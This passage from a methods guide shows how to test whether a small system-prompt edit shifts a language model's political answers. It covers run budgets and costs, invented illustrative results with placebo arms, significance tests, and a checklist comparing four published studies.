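| Opposite edit | 60 items × 8 phrasings × 5 replicates | 2,400 |
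| Original, run twice | 60 items × 40 replicates × 2 runs | 4,800 |
| Non-political tasks | 20 tasks × 40 answers × 5 arms | 4,000 |
| Extremist replies | 10,600 replies × 2 arms | 21,200 |
| Total | | 37,200 |

Suppose the system prompt is 4,000 tokens long, answers average 300 tokens, and each judge uses 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens per answer. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the study would cost about $900. Mason's real experiment made 19,118 requests, mostly to a small model, for $68.95. Human coders cost more than the models, since two coders who each spend two minutes on each of 400 answers need about 27 hours in total.

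A researcher who has to reduce the number of runs should cut replicates before phrasings or items. With an open model, the researcher can skip replicates and read the probability of each answer directly, but only for multiple-choice questions.

### Reading the results

In the invented results below, every political answer is classified as taking a left-wing position, a right-wing position or no position. Refusals and balanced summaries count as no position.

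| Arm | Left | Right | No position | Left minus right | Non-political tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | 17% | 59% | 7 points | 90% |
| Original again | 25% | 17% | 58% | 8 points | 91% |
| Placebo edit | 25% | 18% | 57% | 7 points | 90% |
| Edit | 50% | 28% | 22% | 22 points | 83% |
| Opposite edit | 10% | 8% | 82% | 2 points | 90% |

The placebo results nearly match those of the two original runs, so adding a line makes little difference in itself. The lead of left-wing over right-wing answers is 15 points larger under the edit than under the placebo. The eight pairs of phrasings give differences from 7 to 23 points, all in the same direction, so the permutation test gives a *p*-value of 2/256, or 0.008.

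That test covers other phrasings of the edit but not other questions. Suppose the difference has a standard deviation of 30 points across the 60 items and 6 points across the eight pairs of phrasings. The standard error for a claim about both is

$$\sqrt{\frac{30^2}{60}+\frac{6^2}{8}} = 4.4$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 6 to 24 points.

We can conclude from these results that, under this published prompt, telling this model to be direct makes it take political positions much more often, and that the additional positions lean left. Compared with the placebo, the edit raises the share of left-wing answers by 25 points and of right-wing answers by 10. It also makes the model worse at other work, which may be reason enough to drop the instruction.

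These results don't show whether the edit gave the model left-wing views or only exposed an existing lean, because under the original prompt the model took no position in more than half of its answers. The questions on which it did take positions offer a partial check. If its answers to those questions don't change after the edit, exposure is the better explanation.

The results may not hold for other models either. In Helm and Priebe's experiment, a Mistral model and a Qwen model of the same size preferred opposite products. The results also don't describe the company's app.

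### A checklist

The first column of the table below summarises the design as questions. The other columns apply them to four published studies, none of which was designed to test a small edit.

| Question | Chen and colleagues | Kröger and Barkett | Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | Timoneda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | The party named in a one-line system prompt | The ideology in a system prompt | Loaded terms and premises in the question | The views the user revealed |
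| Was there a repeat of the original and a placebo? | Other parties' names work as placebos | Repeats but no placebo | Neutral questions but no placebo | Users with no stated view |
| Did the change have several phrasings? | One way of naming the party | One version of the Grok edit | One pair of wordings per question | One script per kind of user |
| Were there many items? | Thousands of motions per country | Five questions per experiment | Ten topics, worded for both sides | Five topics |
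| Did models answer in their own words? | Only "for" or "against" | Yes | Yes, and on a scale | Yes |
| Were refusals an outcome? | Unusable answers reported in an appendix | Mixed in with other answers | Analysed separately after retries | A main outcome |
| Did people check the scoring? | No need, as a program can read the votes | No stance scores to check | On 200 answers | On 700 classifications |
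| Was there a test for side effects? | Political motions only | Ideological questions only | Political topics only | Pizza as a harmless comparison |
| Did the authors register a plan? | None reported | None reported | Yes | Yes |

Kröger and Barkett's is the only one of the four studies to edit a long, real system prompt, but its test can't show which way the answers moved. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues and Timoneda measured direction and refusals much more carefully, but they didn't edit the system prompt. A researcher could combine these methods by running Kröger and Barkett's before-and-after prompts on POLI-SHIFT's neutral questions and scoring the answers as Timoneda did. The researcher would mainly still need to write several phrasings of each edit, with a placebo for each.
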